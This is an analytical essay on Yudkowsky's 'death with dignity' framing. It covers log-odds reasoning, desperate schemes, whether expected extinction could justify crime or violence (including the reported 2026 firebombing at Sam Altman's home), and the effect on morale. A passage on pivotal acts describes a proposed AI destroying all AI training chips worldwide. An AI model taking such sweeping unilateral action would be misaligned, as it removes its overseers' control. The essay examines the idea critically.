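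In *Gambling with Death*, Stefánsson (2017) criticizes the linearity of standard expected utility theory and argues for a theory without it. Under linearity, a given change in the risk of a bad outcome is worth the same whatever the initial risk, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1.1% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Rejecting linearity doesn't by itself support log odds, which would make the first improvement worth 60 times the second. A nonlinear theory could equally give extra weight to the second improvement because it makes survival more likely than not.

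Bensinger agreed that there was a limit. He would not think hard work worth doing if it only raised unimaginably tiny odds fivefold. Another commenter, who was more hopeful about alignment, put the limit much higher and said that someone with Yudkowsky's apparent odds might reasonably give up on the research. The commenter would never accept a year of torture for an astronomically small improvement in humanity's prospects, and didn't think most people's values would lead them to accept it either.

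Yudkowsky had earlier rejected arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes. He made an exception for a person's small share of a large effort, since any one donor or researcher adds only a little to the probability of success. In his view, such a contribution became Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies a bet at any odds, only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working. His 2022 forecast brings his work closer to that description, but whether it fits depends on what he meant by 0%. People buy insurance against risks of 0.1%, and that probability is far higher than the one in the devil's final offer.

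### Average log odds and the chance of survival

Maximizing average log odds can mean refusing gambles that make survival more likely. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a project is equally likely to raise it to 4% or lower it to 0.1%. The overall chance of survival becomes (4% + 0.1%)/2, or 2.05%, so somebody who wants humanity to survive should accept the gamble. But the log odds are −6.63 bits at 1%, −4.58 at 4% and −9.96 at 0.1%. The gamble lowers the average by about 0.65 bits, to about −7.27, so somebody maximizing average log odds should refuse it.

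A commenter on the post raised this objection with a similar example and pointed out that such a person is inconsistent by the standards of decision theory. As *VNM expected utility theory* explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four reasonable-looking axioms acts as though maximizing the average value of some function. For a person who cares only whether humanity survives, the function can be 1 for survival and 0 for extinction, and its average is the chance of survival.

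Average log odds don't fit this scheme, because they depend on when someone calculates them. Before the project starts, its backers know only that the overall chance of survival is 2.05%, or −5.58 bits. Once they learn how the project went, their log odds will average −7.27. They would therefore expect to lose 1.7 bits by finding out, even though finding out doesn't affect whether anyone survives. The commenter warned that people using this measure might avoid learning facts about their chances of survival. The commenter also wasn't sure which kinds of uncertainty should count as gambles, since the difficulty of alignment is already fixed, unlike the result of a future coin toss.

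The error is reversed when survival is likely. Starting from 90%, a gamble with equal chances of ending at 99.9% or 75% gains about 2.6 bits on average but lowers the overall chance of survival to 87.5%.

Measuring progress in log odds can also hide big differences between projects. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two models, one in which the chance of survival is 0.1% and one in which it is 50%. One project adds one bit of log odds only if the bleak model is right, and another adds one bit only if the hopeful model is right. Both add half a bit on average, but the first raises the overall chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 8.3.

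These problems disappear if people work out the overall probability and then take its log odds. Calculated this way, the gamble from 1% gains about 1.05 bits. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the action that gives the highest overall probability also gives the highest log odds. One commenter compared this to measuring wealth in dollars, which people can do without valuing every dollar equally. Another read Yudkowsky's proposal as a version of "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, with some advice for people whose chances are very low.

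Yudkowsky's definition of dignity as humanity's log odds of survival fits this reading. But in his reply to the objection, he defended something closer to average log odds as a good short-term strategy. He compared it to betting only part of a bankroll. A gambler who stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling it has a 49% chance of having nothing left to bet. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, avoids this by maximizing the average logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

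A series of essays, including one titled "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", calls a wider family of such methods *geometric rationality*. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* criticizes the common argument that repeated betting is enough to justify the Kelly rule. After ten all-or-nothing bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, the gambler has only about a 1 in 840 chance of not being bankrupt, but average wealth across all possible outcomes has still risen by 22%. So someone who cared only about average wealth would stake everything each time.

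Yudkowsky's reply adds the condition that money eventually becomes less valuable as the gambler gets richer. Survival has a similar limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose humanity now has a 1% chance of survival, and a gamble would change that to either 2.1% or zero, with equal likelihood. If no other opportunities follow, the gamble raises the average chance slightly, to 1.05%. But if seven later opportunities will each double the odds, refusing the gamble leads to a 56% chance of survival, and accepting it leads to about 37%. Accepting is worse because the extra bit from winning does little good near the top of the curve, and losing makes every later doubling useless.

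The original commenter answered that people who expect such gains should already have raised their estimate. Anyone who knew that seven doublings were coming would put survival at 56% today, not 1%. This objection limits the bankroll argument, but a pessimist can still use the argument if nearly all hope lies in a few lucky futures. If the seven doublings have only a 2% chance of coming, and humanity otherwise dies, refusing the gamble leaves a 1.1% chance of survival and accepting it leaves 0.7%. Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something unlikely happened and people made good use of it.

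The commenter accepted that log odds could still help guide step-by-step improvements to a plan. Similarly, some programs for solving logic puzzles change one piece at a time to reduce the number of broken rules, even though only a solution that breaks no rules is useful.

### Why low odds favour risk

Below 50%, the logistic success curve bends upward, so a gain of several bits adds more probability than an equal loss removes. Suppose a plan has an even chance of adding three bits or removing three. Starting from 1%, success raises survival to about 7.5% and failure lowers it to about 0.13%, for an average of 3.8%. Starting from 90%, the same plan leads to 98.6% or 52.9%, an average of about 76%, while starting from 50%, the average stays at 50%.

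Sports teams face this choice when they are far behind. An essay written with Yudkowsky's post in mind describes an American football team 30 points down with eight minutes left. Short, safe passes will probably produce one or two touchdowns, but the team needs four. Its best chance is to throw long passes, even if each has a 95% chance of failing. The essay suggests that coaches often play too safely because a team that loses by 14 looks better than one that loses by 30.

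Somebody who took "dignity" in its everyday sense might make the same mistake as a football coach who tries only to lose by less. When dignity is measured in log odds, a touchdown that narrows the defeat without making a win more likely adds none.

The argument for risk also has a limit, because the figures above assume that success and failure are equally likely. If the three-bit gamble from 1% succeeds with probability q, it raises the overall chance of survival only when 7.48q + 0.126(1 − q) is greater than 1, which requires q to be above about 12%. At 5%, the gamble cuts the overall chance of survival in half, so a desperate plan can be a bad bet even for someone who is almost certain to lose.

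A football coach also knows the score, while people working on AI disagree about how likely survival is. Suppose someone thinks the true chance may be either 1% or 90%. On average, the even three-bit gamble adds 2.8 percentage points in the bleak case and loses 14.2 in the hopeful one. It does harm overall if the hopeful case has more than about a one-in-six chance of being right. People drawn to high-risk plans by a bleak forecast have to be very confident in it, because they could do the most damage if it is wrong.

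### Convenient assumptions

Some people go further than taking a long shot and plan as though it will work. Yudkowsky imagines a reader who uses expected utility to defend a clever but almost certainly misguided scheme. The reader argues that if the scheme can't work, everyone dies anyway, so the only worlds worth planning for are those where it can.

Yudkowsky answers that if people survive, it is much more likely to be because of some surprise that nobody specified than because of the one a particular scheme required. He adds that people seldom stop at one convenient assumption. In MIRI's 2017 dialogue, the investor, Amber, assumes away bad news whenever victory looks unlikely enough. Coral, the security expert, can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, and calls doing it more often "sheer madness". If a plan needs four unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of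 being true, the chance that all four are true is only 0.16%.

He also thinks first impressions are far too hopeful in a field this new, where engineers can't fully test a system before they have to rely on it. A scheme that looked certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that looked 40% likely would have none. Finally, he expects most such schemes to do harm. The people who invent them tend to dismiss objections by saying everyone is doomed otherwise, and they take resources away from sounder work.

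Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's assumptions gives the right answer if the assumptions are independent, but often they won't be. If the first has a 20% chance, and each of the other three has an 80% chance once the ones before it are true, all four hold about 10% of the time. Amber's more serious mistake is to stop accounting for the chance that the assumptions are false. Suppose a scheme would save humanity half the time if four independent assumptions held, each with a 20% chance. It adds about 0.08 percentage points to the chance of survival, less than a modest project that adds 0.1 points without needing any of them. Somebody who treats the assumptions as true would think the scheme adds 50 points.

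The Effective Altruism Forum essay recommends weighting possible worlds by both how likely they are and how much a person could affect them. In its example, a card player would pay $100 to win and gains $1 by resigning early. The player should resign once the chance of winning falls below 1%, but will never do so if they consider only the hands where they can still win. Weighting by both factors is better than refusing to plan for unlikely worlds, because the most useful work is sometimes in an unlikely world.

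A little evidence suggests that people make convenient assumptions without noticing. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes an exercise in which players of the puzzle game Baba Is You had to write a complete plan for a level, with a probability for each step, before trying anything. Three junior alignment researchers each decided that their level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. Each was wrong three times in a row, and only one lowered his estimate, to 60%.

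If nine independent predictions each had a 70% chance of being right, all nine would fail about once in 50,000 tries. These nine came from three people making repeated attempts, so they weren't independent, but the result is still hard to explain as bad luck. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed after giving a suitably low estimate. A third gave about even odds on each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were.

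The junior researchers' reasoning made some sense because somebody had designed the levels to be solvable. If only one assumption could make a solution possible, it had to be true. But they wrongly thought they had considered every route. AI researchers can make the same mistake, and they have less reason to infer that such an assumption is true, because nobody has promised them that a solution exists. However, puzzle designers deliberately mislead players, and ordinary research problems may be less deceptive.

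Yudkowsky gave another reason for distrusting attractive plans in an exchange with Rohin Shah. He said any consistent account of how a system works will produce a less optimistic forecast than one made by freely combining desired features. Shah didn't see why this had to be true of every reasonable account. A commenter defending Yudkowsky changed "less optimistic" to "no more optimistic", which is easier to support because the best combination a real mechanism can produce may equal, but can't exceed, the best one anyone can wish for.

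None of this justifies treating a scheme that seems 40% likely to work as if it had no chance. Such a scheme is worth trying unless the discount is enormous. Even if its real chance were 1%, it would be a wonderful opportunity for a world that otherwise had a 0.1% chance of survival, provided that success would save everyone.

Taking researchers away from other work is not enough reason to rule out a long shot either. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and moving two researchers to a scheme means losing 0.2 bits of ordinary progress. That lowers the chance of survival by about 0.13 percentage points, so a scheme that would certainly save humanity if it worked needs only about a 0.13% chance of working to make up for the loss. If failure also halves humanity's odds, the required chance rises to about 0.6%. Yudkowsky's objection is decisive only if the schemes he has in mind are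 even less likely to work than that. He believes they are, and people who pick the most promising of many bad schemes will tend to pick the one they have overestimated the most. But whether a particular scheme is that unlikely to work has to be argued case by case.

Yudkowsky's claim about unspecified surprises depends on how many possible surprises there are. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some helpful surprise arrives. General preparation would raise the chance of using any such surprise by ten percentage points, which would add 0.2 points to the chance of survival. A specialised scheme would guarantee survival, but only if its own surprise arrives. If there are a hundred equally likely surprises, the scheme adds 0.02 points, a tenth of what general preparation adds. If there are three, the scheme adds 0.67 points and is the better choice. Yudkowsky thinks hope is spread thinly across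 many possibilities, which would favour general preparation, but he has no way to count surprises that nobody has thought of.

Ladish distinguishes convenient assumptions from things that any successful plan needs, but the probabilities multiply the same way in both cases. Four independent requirements at 20% each have a 0.16% chance of all being met. If every successful plan needs all four, 0.16% is humanity's whole chance of survival, and work on any one of them is worthwhile. If only one person's favourite plan needs them, other plans may have much better prospects, and its supporters should be looking at those.

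It is hard to tell which case applies. The players in the puzzle exercise thought their assumptions were necessary, and they were wrong every time. People can check by looking for a plan that succeeds without the supposed requirement, or by asking someone with a different view of alignment to find one. They can also notice whether they are working on the requirement or merely counting on it. A researcher who believes that a warning system is useless unless laboratories act on warnings could spend some time finding out what would make a laboratory stop. That researcher can put the chance of success at 5% and change it only if evidence warrants it.

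## Whether expecting extinction licenses rule-breaking or violence

Some critics think Yudkowsky's forecast directly implies that crime can be justified, and that his followers avoid this conclusion only by being inconsistent. A person who expects everyone to die soon seems to have little reason to obey rules, because prison, disgrace and a ruined career matter only to people with a future. The stakes also seem to justify breaking rules. Raising humanity's chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would save, in expectation, about 80,000 of the people now alive, so a crime that achieved this and hurt a few people would appear to do far more good than harm.

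Dignity points don't rule out the argument that expecting extinction licenses rule-breaking or violence. They don't count harm done along the way, and at very low odds of survival they can even favour a gamble. If the argument is wrong, it must be for another reason.

### The answer in the 2022 post

Yudkowsky's imaginary reader keeps proposing clever breaches of ethics. Most involve lying, but Yudkowsky's answer covers anything extreme. He allows that there might be something to discuss if a breach would actually save the world. Since it won't, he sees no reason to commit one, and asks, "Even if you have a price, should you be that cheap?" He writes that his own ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure".

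Yudkowsky gives the example of a suggestion that someone should rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think about the cost of insuring banks, the chance of getting caught, the damage to trust, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. They count all of these as consequences, so when they judge the robbery by its consequences, they decide against it. Others count only the benefit to the poor. If they notice the other problems, they treat them as objections to judging acts by their consequences, rather than as consequences they left out. Yudkowsky advises people who think this way to stop calculating and ask whether something is good or bad behaviour.

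People who overlook the consequences of their plans rarely realize it. Yudkowsky's imaginary reader already knows that effective altruists shouldn't rob banks, and so assumes the warning is for somebody else. Yudkowsky replies that the reader has just proposed the equivalent of a bank robbery.

Yudkowsky also claims that his pessimism makes him "relatively safe" to be around. A desperate optimist may decide that one terrible act will save everyone, but Yudkowsky expects such an act to fail like everything else. He compares the optimist to a film villain whose grand scheme obviously won't work, and himself to someone in the audience.

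This answers part of the charge well. Expecting extinction and believing that a particular crime would help are separate beliefs, and the dangerous person holds both. But Yudkowsky can't guarantee that people who adopt his pessimism will also adopt his distrust of desperate schemes. When the reader says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe, he replies that he failed to teach them whatever he knows, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try. He expects to "play nice" himself because he thinks there won't be any better options, but he doesn't promise to.

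### If a terrible act did help a little

This argument depends on the factual claim that no extreme and unethical act would save the world. A commenter asked what follows if such an act did slightly raise the chance of survival. The question is awkward for Yudkowsky because the rest of his post urges people to value small chances. If a fraud raised the chance of survival from 0.10% to 0.11%, he couldn't dismiss it just because the world would probably end anyway. Talking about "the price point of failure" means treating the world as simply saved or lost, a view that dignity points were supposed to replace.

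He has a better answer in his bank example, which is that a serious breach usually does more harm than good overall. Suppose that stealing money for alignment research would raise humanity's odds by a tenth if nobody found out, but that discovery would discredit the field and lower those odds by three tenths. The theft does harm on average if the chance of discovery is above one in four, and the thief is likely to underestimate that chance.

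But this answer still makes ethics depend on an estimate. In April 2026, some people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI. He said that he hadn't claimed that, and referred them to a 2008 essay in which he argued that good ends don't justify harmful means when humans are deciding. People easily convince themselves that seizing power or hurting an enemy would be best for everybody, so feeling that an exception is justified is poor evidence that it is. Suppose a thousand people each become certain that a serious crime would help save the world, and one of them is right. A firm rule against such crimes gives up one benefit and prevents 999 disasters. A bleak forecast makes the rule more necessary, because it makes more crimes look justified without improving anyone's judgement.

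The 2022 post is less firm than this. Yudkowsky wrote there that he would break his ethics only if doing so "would really actually save the world", and readers who trust their own judgement could interpret that exception broadly. Mowshowitz allows no exceptions for violence in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He calls it ineffective, but adds that "It would be immoral even if it were effective."

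Other people in AI safety agreed that trying to kill someone is evil, but doubted that saying so would dissuade anyone considering it. One commenter was dissatisfied with both approaches, and thought that long arguments that terrorism doesn't work unsettle readers who expected to hear, first and loudly, that it is wrong. The practical argument may reach someone who already believes that the stakes override ordinary morality, but a person restrained only by that argument has to be convinced again each time they consider a new scheme.

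### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's exception was not entirely hypothetical, because he and others at MIRI had long discussed pivotal acts, single large actions that would stop anyone from building dangerous AI afterwards. His usual example was having a carefully limited AI destroy all the specialised AI training chips in the world. He offered it to show how powerful such an AI would need to be, and said it was not the act he would choose. The idea of a pivotal act comes from the same worry as the post, that careful laboratories can't save the world just by holding back.

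Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, criticized this way of thinking the month the post appeared. He objected to the intention as well as the act, because a laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals by force gives them reason to distrust it, race against it and prepare to defend themselves, even if it never builds the AI it needs. Critch also thought that people who said AI companies wouldn't restrain each other were too quick to conclude that one company had to act alone. Governments and other outsiders could step in, particularly if developers showed them convincing evidence of the danger.

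Suppose an international agreement has a 10% chance of saving humanity (the numbers here are invented), and one laboratory has a secret plan with a 1% chance of working if there is no agreement. If the plan leaks before anyone tries to carry it out, and the leak reduces the agreement's chance to 8%, humanity's overall chance falls from 10% to about 9%, even counting the chance that the plan works.

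Critch's objection won't persuade someone who thinks there is no chance of an agreement, since the plan would have nothing to spoil. But that person has to be very sure, and so does everyone else in the laboratory who makes the same judgement about a different plan. By 2022, Yudkowsky himself doubted pivotal acts because nobody knew how to align an AI strong enough to perform one. Critch's objection would still apply if somebody solved that problem.

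### The *TIME* article and lawful force

In March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME* that governments halt the training of the most powerful AI systems everywhere, including by militaries. He wanted them to track AI chips and, if a country defied the ban, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

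Opponents summarised this as a call to bomb data centres, and some treated it as disguised incitement. Yudkowsky answers them in his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (13 April 2026). He says that *TIME* gave him one day to write the article, but that he chose those words carefully to describe states defending a ban that was already working. He did not mean a man with a truck bomb attacking one data centre while the others kept running.

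He also calls the claim that he proposed "nuking datacenters" a fabrication, since a conventional missile would be enough. A commenter found an older interview in which he had imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had since withdrawn the remark and apologised, explaining that he was speaking off the cuff about what a surviving world might look like. His opponents had some basis for the confusion, although the *TIME* proposal was for conventional strikes.

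The essay's main distinction is between force that people can predict and avoid and force they can't. Citizens know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will arrest them. The law may be unjust, but they can learn what it requires, and the threats come from only a few sources. A vigilante can strike anyone for reasons known only to the vigilante. Yudkowsky thinks most people correctly feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence.

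He would apply the same principle to countries. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the great powers should say plainly that they are terrified and will destroy it unless North Korea shuts it down. He wants the threat to be so clear that nobody has to carry it out, and gives examples of wars that began because a government misread a warning.

One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than chaotic revenge, but not that states always use force predictably. The English Parliament justified taking up arms against Charles I by claiming that he had broken established rules. Modern states also use force arbitrarily when their leaders exempt themselves from the law. Yudkowsky's test therefore concerns how force is used rather than who uses it. An airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty could pass the test because the country had fair warning,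 yet still be hard to defend under international law. But the objection does not help justify violence by a lone attacker, who follows no rules that others can learn.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

Yudkowsky wrote the essay because someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on 10 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

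He faces state charges of attempted murder, attempted arson and making threats, which carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

Most of the evidence of motive comes from a document that officers say Moreno-Gama was carrying. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials allege that he wrote about planning to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" from AI, and listed what appeared to be the names of other AI executives. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quoted another passage from the criminal complaint, in which the writer says that anyone who urges others to commit crimes must lead by example to prove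 his sincerity. An account in Moreno-Gama's name on the newsletter platform Substack had also discussed the risk of extinction. A few days after the attack, the FBI said it still had work to do on that material.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says instead that he was suffering from acute psychosis and had no desire to hurt anybody, and that he had previously argued in public for peaceful measures against the danger of AI. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

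On 8 July, the court heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The defendant was receiving treatment, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

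Reporters soon found that he had used a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. The group also says that he had no role in it and attended none of its events, and that it banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

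*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That could come from someone planning violence or from someone planning to write to a senator. The sender had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that stages protests at AI companies, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group says it gave him a firm "yes" and that he then stopped posting.

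### Why Yudkowsky says violence would fail

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mostly argues that no act of this kind could achieve its purpose. Any ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because a system built in Iceland would be as deadly to people in California as one built next door. Individuals and companies are also replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its chips. If a researcher died in an accident just before making a discovery, someone else would make it a few months later.

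He contrasts this with opposition to coal. Campaigners who stop one power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, so their results are roughly proportional to their effort. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

He therefore thinks it makes no difference how certain somebody is about the danger. In his analogy, no degree of certainty that a child has terminal cancer would justify a parent in killing puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 built a coalition and, eventually, an international system to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

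One commenter objected to the puppy analogy because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. A would-be attacker probably believes that Altman is helping to drive the AI race and that removing him would gain time. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. That comparison fits the mistake better, because the bomber also attacks a real or imagined cause and ignores what would happen next.

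The argument that an attack could gain time is also a stronger challenge to Yudkowsky than he admits. A few months might be valuable to people who expect governments to act or researchers to make progress, and even a small delay would normally earn some dignity points. But a delay helps only if people use it well. Those who hope for a law have the most to lose from an attack, because lawmakers would associate their cause with murder and be less likely to pass it.

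Another commenter asked whether unlawful violence could, like a hunger strike, show the public that people regard the situation as extreme. But hunger strikers endanger only themselves. Someone else had already noted that an attack also makes the attacker, and perhaps the whole movement, look violently insane.

Yudkowsky supports his case with statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often, especially in states with functioning police. He doesn't cite them in detail, and commenters dispute their reliability at length. One person who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. The review included a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues that combined laboratory experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Articles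 about nonviolent protests raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Articles about violent protests had no clear effect; the estimate was slightly below zero, and its margin of error included zero.

These experiments support the claim that violence doesn't win people over. They are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's further claim that it makes people less sympathetic to a movement. They also measured opinions just after participants read an article, not whether a law passed.

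A critic of the review argued that successful violent movements hide or excuse their violence once in power, and that researchers are reluctant to publish a paper finding that violence works. The critic mentioned the American revolutionaries and the Weathermen, a militant group whose former members later obtained good university positions. Others replied that a former member's career doesn't show whether the group achieved its aims, and that eighteenth-century revolutions fall outside Yudkowsky's condition about functioning police. The critic is right that such records can be biased, but even a successful revolution replaces only one country's government, and a ban on superintelligence needs the cooperation of many governments that are still in power.

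A few commenters asked what people should do if lawmakers refuse to act, since technology companies have enormous resources for lobbying. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will act. But if he is right, violence doesn't become useful when lawful methods fail. This bleak answer matches the one he gave in 2022.

### Whether the rhetoric was to blame

Some supporters of the AI industry blamed people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that when Yudkowsky and others insist extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if their warnings drive someone to extreme action. She thought apocalyptic language could radicalise young, anxious followers even without a call for violence.

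Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* asks which ideas made throwing the bottle seem reasonable, rather than who threw it. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarises Dossier's argument as a paradox, asking what moral framework would limit people to writing op-eds if the threat is truly existential. Garry's List's *From AI doomerism to Molotov cocktail* objects more narrowly to Stop AI's language. The group had described its own protests as a way to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder" of everyone on Earth, and the article argues that a reader could conclude that killing Altman was self-defence.

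The complaint about language is stronger than the paradox. People can believe in an enormous danger and still only write op-eds, because they think op-eds and laws might reduce it and violence wouldn't. But the phrase "attempted murder" suggests that there is a culprit and a right to stop him by force. Yudkowsky usually describes a situation in which any executive who quit would soon be replaced, which doesn't suggest a culprit or a right to use force.

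The Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, responded on the day of the attack. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), its head, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. He did not discuss whether warnings about extinction had contributed to it.

PauseAI did discuss it, and said it was opportunistic and wrong to use one man's actions to discredit peaceful campaigners. It argued that frightened people look for something to do, and that without organised, peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This is plausible, but the case gives it little support. The suspect had access to PauseAI's server for two years, and Stop AI's firm answer ended the conversation, apparently without changing his mind. Both groups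 enforced their rules, which kept advocacy of violence out of their forums. That may be all moderators can do, but it also meant that nobody there was still talking to him. If these movements do steer other frightened people away from violence, the news would not report it.

Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from AI, took a position between these two. He didn't think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but he acknowledged that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He wanted the community to work continually to prevent radicalisation.

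Others pointed out that AI companies had spread the same fears. Altman responded to the attack by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agrees that anxiety about AI must not turn into violence, but finds the request hollow because Altman had spent a decade warning about AI himself. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) treats the attack as part of a wider backlash, in which extinction was not the only cause of anger. Days earlier, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Opposition to data centres is mostly about electricity bills, noise and jobs.

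### What one case can show

If prosecutors are right about who carried out the attack and what he wrote, it shows that someone who believed AI would soon kill everyone could come to see violence as a response. The belief seems to have shaped the choice of target, since general distress would not easily explain a document about extinction and a list of AI executives.

It is much harder to say whether he would have attacked anyone without that belief. If the defence is right about psychosis, he might have fixed on another cause, or the fear of extinction might have made his illness worse. A trial may establish his state of mind, but it can't show what he would have done if he had never heard the warnings.

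One attack is also too little evidence to estimate how dangerous such warnings are in general. By a standard statistical calculation, one event in a given period is compatible with an underlying average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events. A second warning sign helps only a little. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the campaign group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had reportedly suggested that the group abandon nonviolence, and he disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of its leaders. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* still finds no clear trend of violence related to AI.

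The evidence about "death with dignity" is weaker still. Nothing reported about the suspect shows that he had read the 2022 post or thought in its terms. He could have learned about the danger of extinction from AI executives, scientists' public statements or PauseAI's server. Even a proven link between fear of extinction and violence wouldn't show what Yudkowsky's framing adds, because it combines a frightening forecast with an instruction to keep one's ethics. The forecast might push some readers towards violence while the instruction holds others back. Measuring the difference would require comparing people who absorbed both with people who absorbed only the forecast, and nobody has done that.

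Yudkowsky had foreseen at least part of the risk. In 2022 he had an imaginary reader ask whether it was unwise to speak so plainly, since it might drive fools to desperation. He answered that he had spent years trying not to panic people and that it hadn't helped. He accepted that some might do "unhelpful things", but thought humanity was still more likely to survive if people could discuss the danger openly. In 2026 he argued that leaders were right to ask their followers to behave, but that mental illness is too common for anyone to expect leaders to succeed every time. That is a fair limit on blame, but writers who know that a few readers will be unwell can still choose words that are less likely to give those readers a target. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argues for this kind of restraint.

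## Whether the framing demoralizes people or steadies them

Many readers of the 2022 post worried that it would make people too miserable to help. Others said it had calmed them, and a few said it was why they started working on alignment.

### What readers reported

One reader said the post had brought them to tears and suggested that MIRI's sympathisers work on mental health. They guessed that thinking about extinction every day was seriously harming between 10% and 40% of AI safety researchers. Another reader, replying to a reminder that facing reality doesn't have to mean feeling awful, said that for someone with their temperament it did, and that they were going drinking. A third couldn't understand why so many people had upvoted the post, and didn't expect it to make them happier or more productive.

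Ladish mentioned a discouraged alignment researcher in the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. That discouragement is more serious than one bad evening, because the field can't easily replace such people. But the report is second-hand, and Ladish wasn't sure how large the effect was. Constant predictions of failure would also be just as discouraging if Yudkowsky had never used the word "dignity".

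By contrast, one reader said the post, together with a technical report whose strategy looked unworkable, had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". They planned to set aside four days that month to see whether they could make any progress. After that it would probably be a hobby, since they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. A second reader described the same experience and a decision to "somewhat radically re-orient my life", and a third had decided not to leave the problem to the experts.

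None of these three gave dignity as their reason. The first was moved by discovering that nobody knew what to do. The one who no longer trusted the experts to manage alone also said that Yudkowsky "is not a god", and was happy to imagine living to see a utopia, a hope Yudkowsky had told people not to invest in.

Some readers did like the framing. One thought it sane and healthy to stop needing to believe that a plan would work, and compared it to "noticing your feet on the ground", which they said was a more joyful place to live. Someone replied that this didn't seem true. Turner said it did for him, though it had been false at some periods of his life. Another reader sent the post to their elderly father, who had no idea why anyone worried about AI. His reply, that no one gets out alive and that they should pray, somehow helped.

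### Why the comments can't settle it

Readers who comment are not a random sample. Suppose 10,000 people read the post, and it discouraged 1,000 of them and inspired 500. If one in 25 of the inspired readers commented and one in 200 of the discouraged readers did, the thread would contain 20 stories of inspiration and five of discouragement, although discouragement was twice as common. The bias could equally run the other way, since upset people also have a reason to comment.

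The comments also can't show what would have happened without the post. Someone who was already reading technical reports on alignment might have started work that spring anyway. The post wasn't the only bad news, either. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby recalls "a few events" in April 2022 that made many people sharply more pessimistic.

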